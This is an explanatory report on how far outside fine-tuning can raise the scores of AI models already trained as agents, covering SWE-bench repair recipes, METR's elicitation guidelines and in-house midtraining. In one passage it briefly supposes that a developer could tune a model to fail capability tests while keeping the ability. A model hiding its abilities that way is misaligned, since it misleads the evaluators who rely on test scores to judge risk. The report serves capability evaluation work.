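# Fine-Tuning Gains on AI Models Already Trained as Agents

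## What agent fine-tuning is and what headroom means

Agent fine-tuning is further training that makes an already trained AI language model better at tasks with many steps, such as repairing a program, searching the web for an answer or administering a server. Companies and academic groups use it to get more out of models they did not build. Evaluators use it to learn what a model could do in the wrong hands or after its next update, since a model may score lower at release than it would with a little more work. The first models that outsiders fine-tuned this way had been trained mostly to chat, and practice on multi-step tasks raised their scores a great deal. Developers now do that training themselves, at large scale, before release. How much an outsider can still gain, and what a small gain implies about unused abilities, matters to anyone who uses test scores to measure risk.

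### One bug fix, step by step

A user of requests, a Python library for sending web requests, reported a bug. When a program supplied the request method as bytes, `b'GET'`, the library converted it to the text `"b'GET'"`, including the prefix and quotation marks. Servers don't support that method, and the user got a "404 Not Found" reply. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo this bug report and a copy of the library's code, and published the full transcript of what followed.

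The model first searched for `sessions.py`, the file the user had named, and got two hits. It treated one as a leftover from the build process and opened the other, which has 671 lines. It searched that file and found the faulty conversion at line 428, where it added a check that decodes raw bytes into text. It then wrote a short script that sends a request with a bytes method, ran it, got the success code 200, deleted the script and submitted its changes. The repair took ten actions and passed the project's tests, although the maintainers' own fix was neater because it called a function the library already had for this purpose.

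The model here is GPT-4 Turbo, a network that takes in and produces text. It cannot open a file by itself, so it relies on a scaffold, the program around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and carries out its actions. This scaffold, also named SWE-agent, starts with a prompt that explains the setting and documents the available commands. At each turn the model writes a short piece of reasoning and one command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads next. It shows files 100 lines at a time, rejects edits with certain syntax errors, shortens all but the five latest outputs to one line each, and ends the attempt after three malformed replies in a row.

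An agent is a language model run in such a loop, where it chooses actions and sees their results. Many recent papers call the scaffold a harness, and *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) describes an agent as "a model together with its harness". The choice of scaffold can change a score substantially. On a set of 300 bug reports, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with SWE-agent and 11.0% with an ordinary command line. To measure the effect of training on a model, researchers therefore have to use the same scaffold before and after.

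A trajectory is the full record of the model's reasoning, its actions and their results in one attempt. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) treat the history $h_t$ at step $t$ as the bug report followed by each action so far and its output, in order. A model with weights $\theta$ assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ to every possible next action $a_t$, given that history. Fine-tuning changes $\theta$ but not the scaffold.

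The bug in requests is one of the tasks in SWE-bench, a standard benchmark built from real bug reports in 12 Python projects. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues explain in *SERA* (2026) that an attempt succeeds if the change makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. Results vary between attempts, so researchers also report pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. SWE-agent with GPT-4 solved 17.9% of 300 tasks in an average run, but 32.7% at least once in six runs.

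### From web text to agent

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection, mostly from the web. This text includes plenty of code but hardly any records of agents at work. In chat training, which comes next, the model imitates written examples of good replies, and then developers reward it for replies that people, or a model of people's preferences, rate more highly. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that this last stage is formally a decision problem of length one, in which the model receives a prompt, gives one response and gets a reward $r(a)$, and the episode ends. The model therefore gets no reward at this stage for noticing at step 12 of a task that step 5 was a mistake.

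Agentic reinforcement learning lengthens the episode. The model attempts multi-step tasks with tools, each action can change the environment, the model sees only part of the result, and training updates it towards the attempts that score well. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues the quantity to maximise changes from $\mathbb{E}[r(a)]$ to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

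the expected sum of rewards over a whole trajectory $\tau$, where $s_t$ is the state of the environment and the factor $\gamma$, a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. In coding the reward often comes only at the end, when the tests run. The chip maker NVIDIA describes a typical set-up in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026): the model works on bug reports inside OpenHands, a widely used open scaffold, and compilation errors, failing tests and passing tests determine its reward.

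Developers have also begun to introduce agent data earlier. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes midtraining, a stage between pretraining and later fine-tuning that uses hundreds of billions of tokens (word fragments). In the paper's own recipe, also from NVIDIA, a tenth of the material is agent trajectories, more than a million of them. The paper's wider collection of trajectories covers over ten scaffolds. The Chinese developer Qwen reports in its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) that it generated coding tasks with automatic checks at large scale and used them in both midtraining and reinforcement learning. All of this is in-house training, meaning agent training by the model's own developer before release. An outsider who downloads or rents access to such a model starts with one that has already had this training.

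### What an outsider can do to a finished model

Outsiders can use broadly the same two methods as developers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given examples, here usually successful trajectories. Training raises the probability of the reasoning and commands in each example but normally skips the environment's outputs, such as test logs, because the model doesn't have to imitate them. Singhal and colleagues found that including those outputs made results worse.

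The examples can come from a stronger model, called the teacher. This is cheap and works well, but Shen and colleagues note that the teacher's ability largely limits the student's. They add that this approach may stop working when no stronger teacher exists, as is the case for anyone trying to improve one of the best models. The alternative is to train the model on its own attempts. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) uses the simplest version, rejection sampling, which runs the model on many tasks, discards the failures and trains on the successes. Golubev and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open chat model. They ran it ten times on each of 7,249 tasks and kept the 6,548 trajectories that passed the tests, about one in eleven.

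They then went on to reinforcement learning, the other tool. Here the model keeps generating fresh attempts as it improves, and learns from failures as well as successes. For each task they sampled ten trajectories, gave each a reward $R$ of 1 if the tests passed and 0 if not (with a penalty for attempts that ran too long), and compared every attempt with its own group:

$$\hat{A}^{(i)} = \frac{R(\tau^{(i)}) - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \delta}.$$

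$\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ten rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose three of the ten attempts succeed and none runs too long. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.5 and each failure about −0.65. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If all ten attempts fail or all ten succeed, every advantage is zero and the task has no effect on that round of training. A model therefore learns most from tasks it solves some of the time.

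Supervised fine-tuning is much cheaper than reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues used it to train a competitive open coding agent for about $2,000, including the cost of generating the data, and estimate that reinforcement learning would have cost 26 times as much for the same performance. Golubev and colleagues used 128 high-end graphics processors for reinforcement learning. That method also requires a sandbox for every attempt and people who can manage an unstable training process.

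### Why evaluators train models they did not build

Elicitation means trying to get a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, scaffolding or further training. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the purpose as avoiding underestimates of what a model can do and of what skilled or malicious users could achieve by unlocking hidden capabilities. A default score measures only one configuration at one point in time. The developer may release a better-tuned version a month later, and anyone with the weights, whether published or stolen, can train the model however they like. An outside evaluator may also worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the test without removing the underlying ability.

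Such improvements used to cost little relative to their effect. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published techniques of this kind and estimated that most raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

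METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, addressed this concern with a procedure in its 2024 elicitation guidelines. The procedure is meant to produce a score that reflects what a plausible amount of further work could achieve, without the evaluator having to do all of that work. The evaluator first gives the model a good scaffold and basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. In the next step, which is laborious, the evaluator reads the failed attempts and judges whether modest effort would remove each failure.

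Some failures lower a model's score a lot but have little to do with its ability, such as when it refuses, gets the command format wrong, or submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. METR calls these failures spurious. A little training data or a change to the scaffold should fix them on practically every task, so the evaluator corrects them even in the final test, either by fixing and rerunning the attempt or by counting it as a success. Other failures have no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept or loses track of information from earlier in the attempt. The evaluator tries to train these away on a separate set of practice tasks, and counts any that still occur in the final test as real limitations. METR also allows for cases in between, where a fix for one task does harm on another. For example, a model that checks every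 step may run out of budget, while one told to hurry may make mistakes.

Golubev and colleagues print a clear case of a spurious failure. Before any fine-tuning, their Qwen model located the right function, explained a sensible repair and wrote the line of code for it, but put the wrong label on its command block. The scaffold could not extract a command, and the repair never reached the file. The failures that Yang and colleagues sorted look different. Of 248 unsuccessful attempts by GPT-4 Turbo, 52% ended in a repair that was wrong or too narrow, which better formatting would not have helped. Another 23% got stuck in a loop of failed edits. Those are harder to place, because a more forgiving editing tool might have rescued some of them. (A language model did the sorting; it agreed with the researchers on 87% of a small sample.)

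The procedure depends on the evaluator's guess about what more effort would achieve. METR called it an early draft, hoped that a small experienced team could carry it out within a month, and warned that misjudging failures could make the estimate too high or too low. Training the model replaces part of that guess with a measurement, as METR tried to do with GPT-4.

### Residual gain and headroom

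Let $M$ be a model that its developer has already trained as an agent, and let $S(M)$ be its score on a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed scaffold and number of attempts. Let $b$ be the budget of whoever wants to improve $M$, including access and skill as well as money for data and compute. Someone with the weights can do things that a developer's fine-tuning service does not permit, and METR thought that people with such access would likely get better results than it did. The AI Security Institute likewise matches its elicitation effort to the skill, knowledge and computing power of different attackers.

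The residual gain is the score after tuning minus the score before:

$$G(b) = S(M_{\text{tuned}}) - S(M).$$

If a model solves 60 tasks in 100 before an outsider trains it and 64 afterwards, the residual gain is four points. It can be negative, since training can also damage a model. Headroom is the largest such gain that any method within the budget could give:

$$H(b) = \max_{m \,\in\, \text{methods within } b} \big[\, S(m(M)) - S(M) \,\big].$$

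$H$ is never below zero, because leaving the model unchanged is one of the methods, and it cannot fall as the budget grows. Nobody can observe $H$ directly, because that would mean trying every method. Each tuning experiment gives one value of $G$, which can exceed $H$ only through measurement error. That error is not negligible. Six runs of SWE-agent on the same 300 tasks, with nothing changed between them, scored from 17.3% to 18.7%.

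Headroom is hard to interpret without knowing the fine-tuning budget. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning that elicits an ability the model already has from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. The two cases can look identical before training, because a model may score zero whether it lacks the ability or has it but doesn't show it. But elicitation may need very little data and compute, so at a modest budget $H$ mostly reflects latent capability, meaning what the model could do with modest further effort but does not do by default. At a budget close to the developer's own, $H$ also includes skills the model would have to learn from scratch.

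Suppose an outsider applies a recipe that once added twenty points to a chat model, and it adds two to a model already trained as an agent. The developer's training may have reduced $H$ to almost nothing, so that no method within this budget could add much more. Or it may have only made $G$ harder to get, by fixing the malformed commands and premature submissions that almost any recipe would have fixed, while a better method within the same budget would still produce a large gain. Both explanations predict the same two points. Under the first, the model's default score is close to what an attacker with that budget could reach, but under the second, it may be far too low an estimate.

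## Gains on early chat models and small open models

Most recipes that add twenty points or more to a model's score train it on a stronger teacher's successful trajectories, sometimes with reinforcement learning afterwards. The models that gained the most started from very low scores.

### The first recipes, in 2023

In *FireAct* (2023), Chen, Shu and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They used 500 trajectories in which GPT-4 answered such questions by writing out its reasoning, sending search queries and reading the results. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 14.8% to 26.2% for Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a stronger model, gained less, rising from 31.4% to 39.2%.

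Zeng, Liu and colleagues used a wider range of tasks in *AgentTuning* (2023). They collected 1,866 trajectories, mostly from GPT-4, on six kinds of task, including online shopping, database queries and household chores in a text game. They mixed these with ordinary chat data and trained the Llama 2 chat models on the mixture to produce AgentLM. The largest model's weighted average score on these tasks rose from 0.27 to 2.55, compared with 2.75 for GPT-4. Its score also rose on six other kinds of task that were absent from the training data, but by much less, from 0.51 to 1.40, which was close to GPT-3.5's score.

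### One starting model, several recipes

Later work concentrated on repairing software, and many groups started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a chat model specialising in code that Qwen released in late 2024. The usual test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers judged solvable, though the set still has flaws. The model does badly on it before any agent fine-tuning. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 9.0% with mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold, and *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.2% with OpenHands.

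The first obstacle was a shortage of practice tasks. A useful task needs a working copy of the project and tests that distinguish correct repairs from wrong ones. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* supplied 2,438 such tasks from real Python projects. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted them in OpenHands, and fine-tuning on 491 successful trajectories was enough to bring the Qwen model to 20.6%.

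In *SWE-smith* (2025), Yang, Lieret and colleagues got around the shortage by adding bugs to working code, which gave them about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects. They trained the same Qwen model on 5,016 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it reached 40.2%, this time with the SWE-agent scaffold.

Song and colleagues describe the process in the most detail. They took about 27,700 tasks from four public collections, including SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, and used two strong open models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, as teachers. The teachers attempted each task three to twelve times in R2E-Gym, a lighter version of OpenHands, which blocked commands that would let them look up the real fix in the project's history. These attempts produced about 52,800 successful trajectories, of which the researchers kept fewer than a quarter. They dropped very long trajectories and those with malformed actions. They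 also dropped tasks that the teachers always or never solved, so the student would learn from problems of medium difficulty. This last filter raised the trained model's score from 54.2% to 57.8%.

The paper's data table lists 12,567 trajectories after filtering, but the text refers to about 60,000 training instances. The researchers trained for five passes over the data, which may explain the difference.

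Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 61.4%. Early in training, about a fifth of the attempts used up their budget without submitting a repair and earned no reward, although 24.3% of those had already fixed the bug. The model kept writing and revising tests instead of submitting. Song and colleagues therefore made the scaffold submit whatever repair existed when the budget ran out, with half the normal reward if it was correct. When they instead tried ignoring the unfinished attempts, as an earlier project had recommended, the reward fell steadily and training collapsed.

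Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) got slightly further without reinforcement learning in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*. They first trained the Qwen model on 300,000 trajectories in which the teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, could read and edit files but not run the project's code. This avoided the work of getting thousands of old projects to run. They then added about 13,000 trajectories with normal execution. The resulting model solved 62.2% of the tasks, compared with 55.7% for a model trained with only the second stage.

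OpenSWE-32B, which scores 62.4%, started from a different kind of model than those in this series. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, trained it from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a general model without the extra code training or the chat training. They spent about $1.47 million building 45,320 runnable tasks and collecting and selecting attempts by GLM-4.7, and kept about 13,000 of those attempts.

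| Recipe | Teacher | Trajectories | Scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, in Song and colleagues | none | none | OpenHands | 6.2% |
| Untuned, in Han and colleagues | none | none | mini-SWE-agent | 9.0% |
| SWE-Gym | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 491 | OpenHands | 20.6% |
| SWE-smith | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5,016 | SWE-agent | 40.2% |
| SWE-Master, supervised only | MiniMax-M2, GLM-4.6 | 12,567 | R2E-Gym | 57.8% |
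| SWE-Master, with reinforcement learning | as above | as above | R2E-Gym | 61.4% |
| SWE-HERO | Qwen3-Coder-480B | about 313,000 | OpenHands | 62.2% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the scaffolds and turn limits differ. Song and colleagues gave the model 150 turns per task, and Ludwig and colleagues gave it 100. These differences probably account for a few points. Fu and colleagues got 59.8% with OpenHands and 62.4% with SWE-agent using the same recipe. The scores in the table still rise from 6.2% to 20.6% to 62.2% with OpenHands alone, so most of the gain must come from training.

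Several parts of that training improved together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. The teachers became much stronger between 2024 and 2026, and the choice of practice tasks also matters. With the same teacher and starting model, Fu and colleagues reached 50.2% using an older public task collection and 62.4% using their own. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the same change added only 2.6 points. The students also came fairly close to their teachers. Qwen3-Coder-480B solves 69.6% of the tasks with OpenHands, about seven points more than the model that learned from it.

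### Starting from zero

The starting scores were lower still outside Python. In *SWE-Bench++*, Wang, Ramalho and colleagues (2025) tested two Qwen2.5-Coder models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 repair tasks in nine other programming languages. Before tuning, the 7B model solved none and the 32B model solved 4. Training on the 5,016 SWE-smith trajectories raised those counts to 5 and 12.

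The researchers also added trajectories from tasks that even the strongest models had failed. They gave the agent hints from the real fix, such as the names and inputs of the functions involved, which raised its success on these tasks from zero to about 70%. A language model then rewrote the agent's reasoning to remove any mention of the hints. When the training data included 800 of these new trajectories, the 7B model solved 20 tasks and the 32B model solved 25, though the 32B model also had twice as many SWE-smith trajectories as before.

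Using more bug reports seems to have helped more than using more trajectories per report. Adding 145 trajectories from 145 different bug reports raised the number of tasks the 7B model solved from 5 to 11. Adding 179 trajectories from only 44 reports raised it from 5 to 7, a gain that could easily be chance.

The 7B model's score quadrupled between its first and last rounds of training, but the model still failed 280 of the 300 tasks. With a baseline this low, the ratio makes the gain look larger than it is.

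The 32B result is more instructive because Ludwig and colleagues ran the same test on a model with the same starting point. Their model solved 44.1% of the tasks, though it was trained only on Python. That is a gain of about 43 points, compared with seven for Wang and colleagues. Ludwig and colleagues used far more data and let the model keep four times as much text in view, but their result shows that seven points was far below the limit for this model.

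### What the models learned

Part of the gain comes from learning to operate the scaffold. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Kimi-Dev* that agents trained from a generic pretrained model often end up unable to use tools effectively or stuck repeating the same actions. Zeng and colleagues had seen similar failures in Llama 2, including many invalid formats and repeated outputs. These became much rarer after tuning, which they took as a sign that the chat models already had some of the underlying ability.

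Ludwig and colleagues discarded any trajectory in which the teacher failed to make exactly one tool call per turn or made three or more errors with the editing tool. Fu and colleagues kept mistakes in the trajectories but excluded those steps from the learning target. The mistake and the error message therefore stay in the student's context, but the student is trained only on what the teacher did next. This should teach it to recover from errors without teaching it to make them.

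As Song and colleagues increased the amount of supervised training, the average attempt fell from about 115 turns to 94 while the score rose, so the model was wasting less effort. Reinforcement learning then lengthened attempts to 111 turns on average, and the model spent many of the extra turns running commands and editing code. Longer attempts help only if the agent uses the extra turns well, which it apparently did after both stages of training.

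The rest is skill at finding the faulty code and working out a correct repair, and it seems to be a large part. After the first stage of Ludwig and colleagues' recipe, the model already scored 57.5%, though it had seen no trajectory that ran the project's tests. The Kimi-Dev results are consistent with this. Its 72B model was first trained on the separate steps of a repair, such as locating the right file, editing the code and writing a test, each as a single question and answer. It then reached 48.6% as an agent after training on only 5,000 public trajectories.

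Fine-tuning on the 491 SWE-Gym trajectories roughly tripled the Qwen model's score. A few hundred examples can hardly teach much software engineering, so this first step probably mostly drew out abilities the model already had. The later steps are harder to explain that way. They used thousands or hundreds of thousands of examples from far stronger teacher models, and some of what the students gained must have been new to them. The full rise from under 10% to over 60% therefore reflects a good deal of teaching as well as the original model's latent capability.

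### Tool names and tool meanings

A model fine-tuned on thousands of trajectories may have learned what its tools do, or only which names to type where. The usual tests cannot distinguish between these because they use the same tools and names as the training data. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, therefore renamed the tools in 16 test environments, using synonyms in one version and meaningless symbols in another. The tools worked as before, and the prompt still described what each one did.

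The AgentLM models from 2023 often did very badly after the renaming. On the online shopping task, the middle-sized one fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and to 3.1 with symbols. It was given the new names, but agents like this one tended to keep calling the old ones. GPT-3.5, which had no training on these trajectories, did slightly better after the renaming. GPT-5-mini, which also had no such training, did well with synonyms on the same task but fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with symbols.

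Gu and colleagues also trained four newer open models to compare each one before and after training. On household chores in a text game, Google's Gemma 3 4B improved from 7.5% to 30.5%. In two tests with renamed tools, the trained model scored 10.5% and 4.5%, while the untrained one scored 7% and 5%, so nearly all of the gain depended on the original names. Results in other environments were less extreme, and the trained models often stayed ahead of the untrained ones even after renaming. Training could also lower scores when the names were unchanged. Qwen3-14B solved every maze before training and 32% of them afterwards.

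An evaluator who trains and tests a model in one scaffold may therefore measure a gain that partly disappears in another. The evaluator may also underestimate the gain if the model scores badly only because it keeps using the tool names it saw in training. In that case, changing the scaffold might recover much of the loss with almost no effort.

### Other coding tasks

Skill at repairing bugs as an agent is also fairly specific. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) compared seven public models that other groups had fine-tuned to fix reported bugs with the models they started from. Three of the four tests came from Django, the web framework that supplies almost half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified: writing a missing function from its description, completing a half-written one, and repairing a broken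 one. The fourth was LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles. The models worked without a scaffold and had one attempt at each problem.

Scores on the Django tests should have risen if fine-tuning had made these models better programmers in general. Instead, the fine-tuned model did worse in 18 of the 28 comparisons and better in 10. Two of the models sometimes failed to follow the instructions, which explains some of the drops. One of them, the 7B model from SWE-smith, fell from 52.9% to 5.9% at writing functions. Without these two models, the count is 11 worse and 9 better, which looks more like no overall change than general harm.

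All four models trained from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B became slightly better at writing whole functions, by 2.5 to 4.7 points, but worse at completing and repairing them. The same training raised their SWE-bench scores by 27 to 33 points. Shibaev and colleagues ran each test only once, so the small differences are weak evidence, but no gain on the other tasks was close to the gain on SWE-bench.

Fu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. After training only on software repair, their 32B model improved by 8 points on a set of competition mathematics problems and by about 5 on science questions. They credit the step-by-step reasoning that debugging requires. But they compared the trained model with a base model without chat training, and such models often lose points because they don't answer in the expected way. Almost any fine-tuning on careful, well-organised answers might have recovered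 some of those points. Most of the models in Shibaev and colleagues' study started from chat versions, which had less room for this kind of improvement.

The gains do carry over well to the same kind of work in a different programming language. Ludwig and colleagues' model repaired bugs in languages that its agent training had not covered. The large first stage mattered most for these languages, and without it the multilingual score was 30.8% instead of 44.1%. Both studies fit a fairly narrow reading of the early gains, in which the models became much better at finding and fixing bugs through a scaffold but only a little better, if at all, at other kinds of programming tasks.

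## How developers' own agent training takes up the gain

Fine-tuning by outsiders helped most when a model's developer had barely trained it to act as an agent. In March 2024, METR published the first comparison between a developer's training and an evaluator's own efforts to improve a model, using GPT-4. OpenAI's training produced most of the improvement. But METR did not fine-tune the model that took the actions, so the comparison does not show how much that would have added.

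### GPT-4 before and after OpenAI's training

METR compared three versions of GPT-4: the model straight after pretraining, the version OpenAI first released, and an update from June 2023. All three share the same pretraining, so any differences come from OpenAI's later training. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it was probably built on a different pretrained model. Each version ran in the same simple scaffold, with a command line and Python as its only tools.

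METR then kept the June version but switched to OpenAI's own format for calling tools, reworked the prompts, and added tools for editing files, browsing the web and organising the model's reasoning. In the most elaborate set-up, the model proposed eight actions at every step and a second model, the reward model, picked the one it rated highest. METR made the reward model by fine-tuning a copy of GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

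The agents attempted 195 tasks from 12 families. Some involved building a small web service, repairing a faulty server or breaking into a very easy practice machine. Others involved finding facts on the web or making rough estimates, and these question-answering and reasoning families made up 61% of the final score. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, a limit METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needs. Scores had levelled off by that point, so a higher limit would probably not have helped much.

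The raw model solved 5% of the tasks and the June version solved 30%, a rise comparable to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's own improvements then raised the score to 38%, but the 30% and 38% scores each have a margin of error of six points, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

OpenAI's share of the gain may be overstated. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and better prompts might have raised its 5% score. METR also chose some task families only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved part of them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents of roughly that strength.

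METR trained only the reward model that judged actions, not the model that chose them, and the rest of the improvement came from prompts and tools. The other eight points therefore don't measure how much an outsider's fine-tuning adds to a model that its developer has already trained. METR listed training the acting model on human demonstrations among the obvious techniques it had not tried. The experiment is evidence that better scaffolding adds little to a competently trained model, but it did not test training on trajectories.

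METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once it has been fine-tuned well for agent work, but also wrote, "We expect substantial headroom to remain." Later fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from under 10% to over 60%, suggest that this expectation was reasonable. However, those fine-tunes relied on teacher models that did not exist in early 2024, and the headroom an outsider can reach on a fixed budget grows whenever a better teacher becomes available.

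### Agent data in the middle of training

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives one of the most open accounts of agent data in mid-training. It describes six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, which are unrelated to the Kimi K2 models discussed below. The largest model first learned from 15.1 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining text, in pieces of 8,000 tokens. Mid-training then added about 1.9 trillion tokens, while the developers extended how much text the model can take in at once from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. They included agent trajectories from the start of this extension, together with long documents, code and reasoning. This timing makes sense because a repair that takes a hundred turns would seldom fit into 8,000 tokens.

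A finished model's score does not show how much this early data contributed. Tencent tested this directly in *Youtu-LLM* (2025), with a model of only two billion parameters. Its researchers produced 200 billion tokens of what they call agentic trajectories, including 70 billion from coding, 60 billion from web research and 25 billion from tool use and planning. The remaining 45 billion contain mathematical solutions and other reasoning, arranged into steps such as planning, acting and reflecting. These resemble an agent's work but do not involve a real environment.

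Even the largest outside efforts look small by comparison. Ludwig and colleagues used roughly 313,000 trajectories, which would total about 31 billion tokens if each were 100,000 tokens long. That is less than a sixth of what Tencent generated for a model one-sixteenth the size.

Tencent then compared two versions of its model, one with an agentic mid-training stage of 340 billion tokens and one without it. Both received the same later training.

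| Test | Without agentic mid-training | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (web research) | 31.1 | 33.9 |
| xbench (web research) | 18.0 | 19.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug repair) | 12.4 | 17.7 |
| EnConda-Bench (setting up software) | 19.8 | 21.5 |
| BFCL V3 (calling functions) | 59.3 | 58.0 |
| τ²-Bench (tool use over many turns) | 12.5 | 15.0 |

The extra training stage helped on five of the six tests, most of all on bug repair, while the score for calling functions fell slightly. The gains are modest in points partly because the version without the stage was not a pure chat model, since the later training that both versions shared already included some agent tasks. The version with the extra stage also apparently trained on more text overall. Some of its lead might therefore have come from more training of any kind, although the gain on bug repair is large enough that this is unlikely to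 explain all of it.

The researchers also tracked progress during the stage, using multiple-choice and completion questions about what an agent should do next. Scores rose quickly over the first 34 billion tokens and then more and more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling of the data added about the same number of points. A few billion tokens of similar trajectories would therefore help a great deal at the start of the stage, but an outsider who adds them to a model that has already seen hundreds of billions should expect very little improvement.

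The results for repeated attempts fit less well with the idea that in-house training only uses up room for improvement. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 26.2% to 33.4%, a gain of 7.2 points, compared with 5.3 points for a single attempt. If mid-training had only made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally, the eight-attempt figure would have risen much less than the single-attempt score. The trained version therefore had more occasional successes for later reinforcement learning to build on, and its developer's work may have raised the score that further training could reach as well as the default score.

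### Simulated tools and real repositories

Real environments are slow and expensive to build, so developers also simulate them. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI did this for a model with about a trillion parameters. Moonshot collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and used language models to generate over 20,000 more, for fields such as financial trading and robot control. It then created thousands of agents by combining various sets of tools and instructions, and wrote tasks for each agent with criteria for success.

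Moonshot produces each trajectory by having one language model play a user with a particular style of speaking, while a simulator stands in for the tools. The simulator tracks what earlier actions changed and sometimes returns errors or partial results. Another model checks each attempt against the criteria, and Moonshot keeps only the successes for supervised fine-tuning. This is the same rejection sampling that outsiders use, but its tens of thousands of examples cover far more tools than any outside recipe did.

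That variety may prevent a weakness Gu and colleagues found in the AgentLM models, which often kept calling familiar tool names after the researchers had changed the names. A model trained on thousands of different tool sets should be more likely to rely on the tools' descriptions. It also has less to learn from an outsider's general examples of tool use.

Moonshot trained its model on software tasks by actually running code, on a system that can run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. It made these tasks from a large number of GitHub bug reports and code changes, and gave them runnable tests. SWE-Gym and later outside projects used the same kind of raw material, so an outsider who fine-tunes such a model on public bug reports is largely repeating its earlier training.

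Kimi K2 solved 65.8% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt as an agent. Moonshot also tested it and several competitors with a fixed procedure, in which the model writes one patch without running tests. The difference between the two scores indicates how much a model benefits from working as an agent.

| Model | Fixed procedure | As an agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 65.8% | +14.0 |
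| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 36.6% | 38.8% | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.4% | 34.4% | −5.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 54.6% | +13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.2% | 72.7% | +22.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 53.0% | 72.5% | +19.5 |

DeepSeek-V3 hardly benefited from the freedom to explore the project and test its changes, and Qwen3-235B did worse with it. The likely reason is that neither had much practice as an agent. (Moonshot took the two Claude scores in the agent column from Anthropic's own publications, so part of their larger differences may come from a better scaffold.)

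Kimi K2 leads DeepSeek-V3 by 27 points as an agent and by 15.2 points with the fixed procedure, where neither model can run anything. More than half of its lead therefore doesn't depend on acting as an agent. Some of that portion may still come from agent training, since practice at finding and fixing bugs could also help with the fixed procedure. The rest presumably comes from pretraining and other training on code.

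### Reinforcement learning in many environments

After supervised fine-tuning, Moonshot let Kimi K2 learn from its own attempts. For each problem $x$, the model produces $K$ attempts $y_1, \dots, y_K$, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r(x,y_i)-\bar r(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $r$ is the reward for one attempt, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that produced the attempts. A term in the sum is zero when the attempt's probability under the new model is $e^{(r-\bar r)/\tau}$ times its probability under the old one. If three attempts in ten earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the probability of each success should be multiplied by $e^{0.7/\tau}$ and that of each failure by $e^{-0.3/\tau}$. A larger $\tau$ keeps the new model closer to the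 old one.

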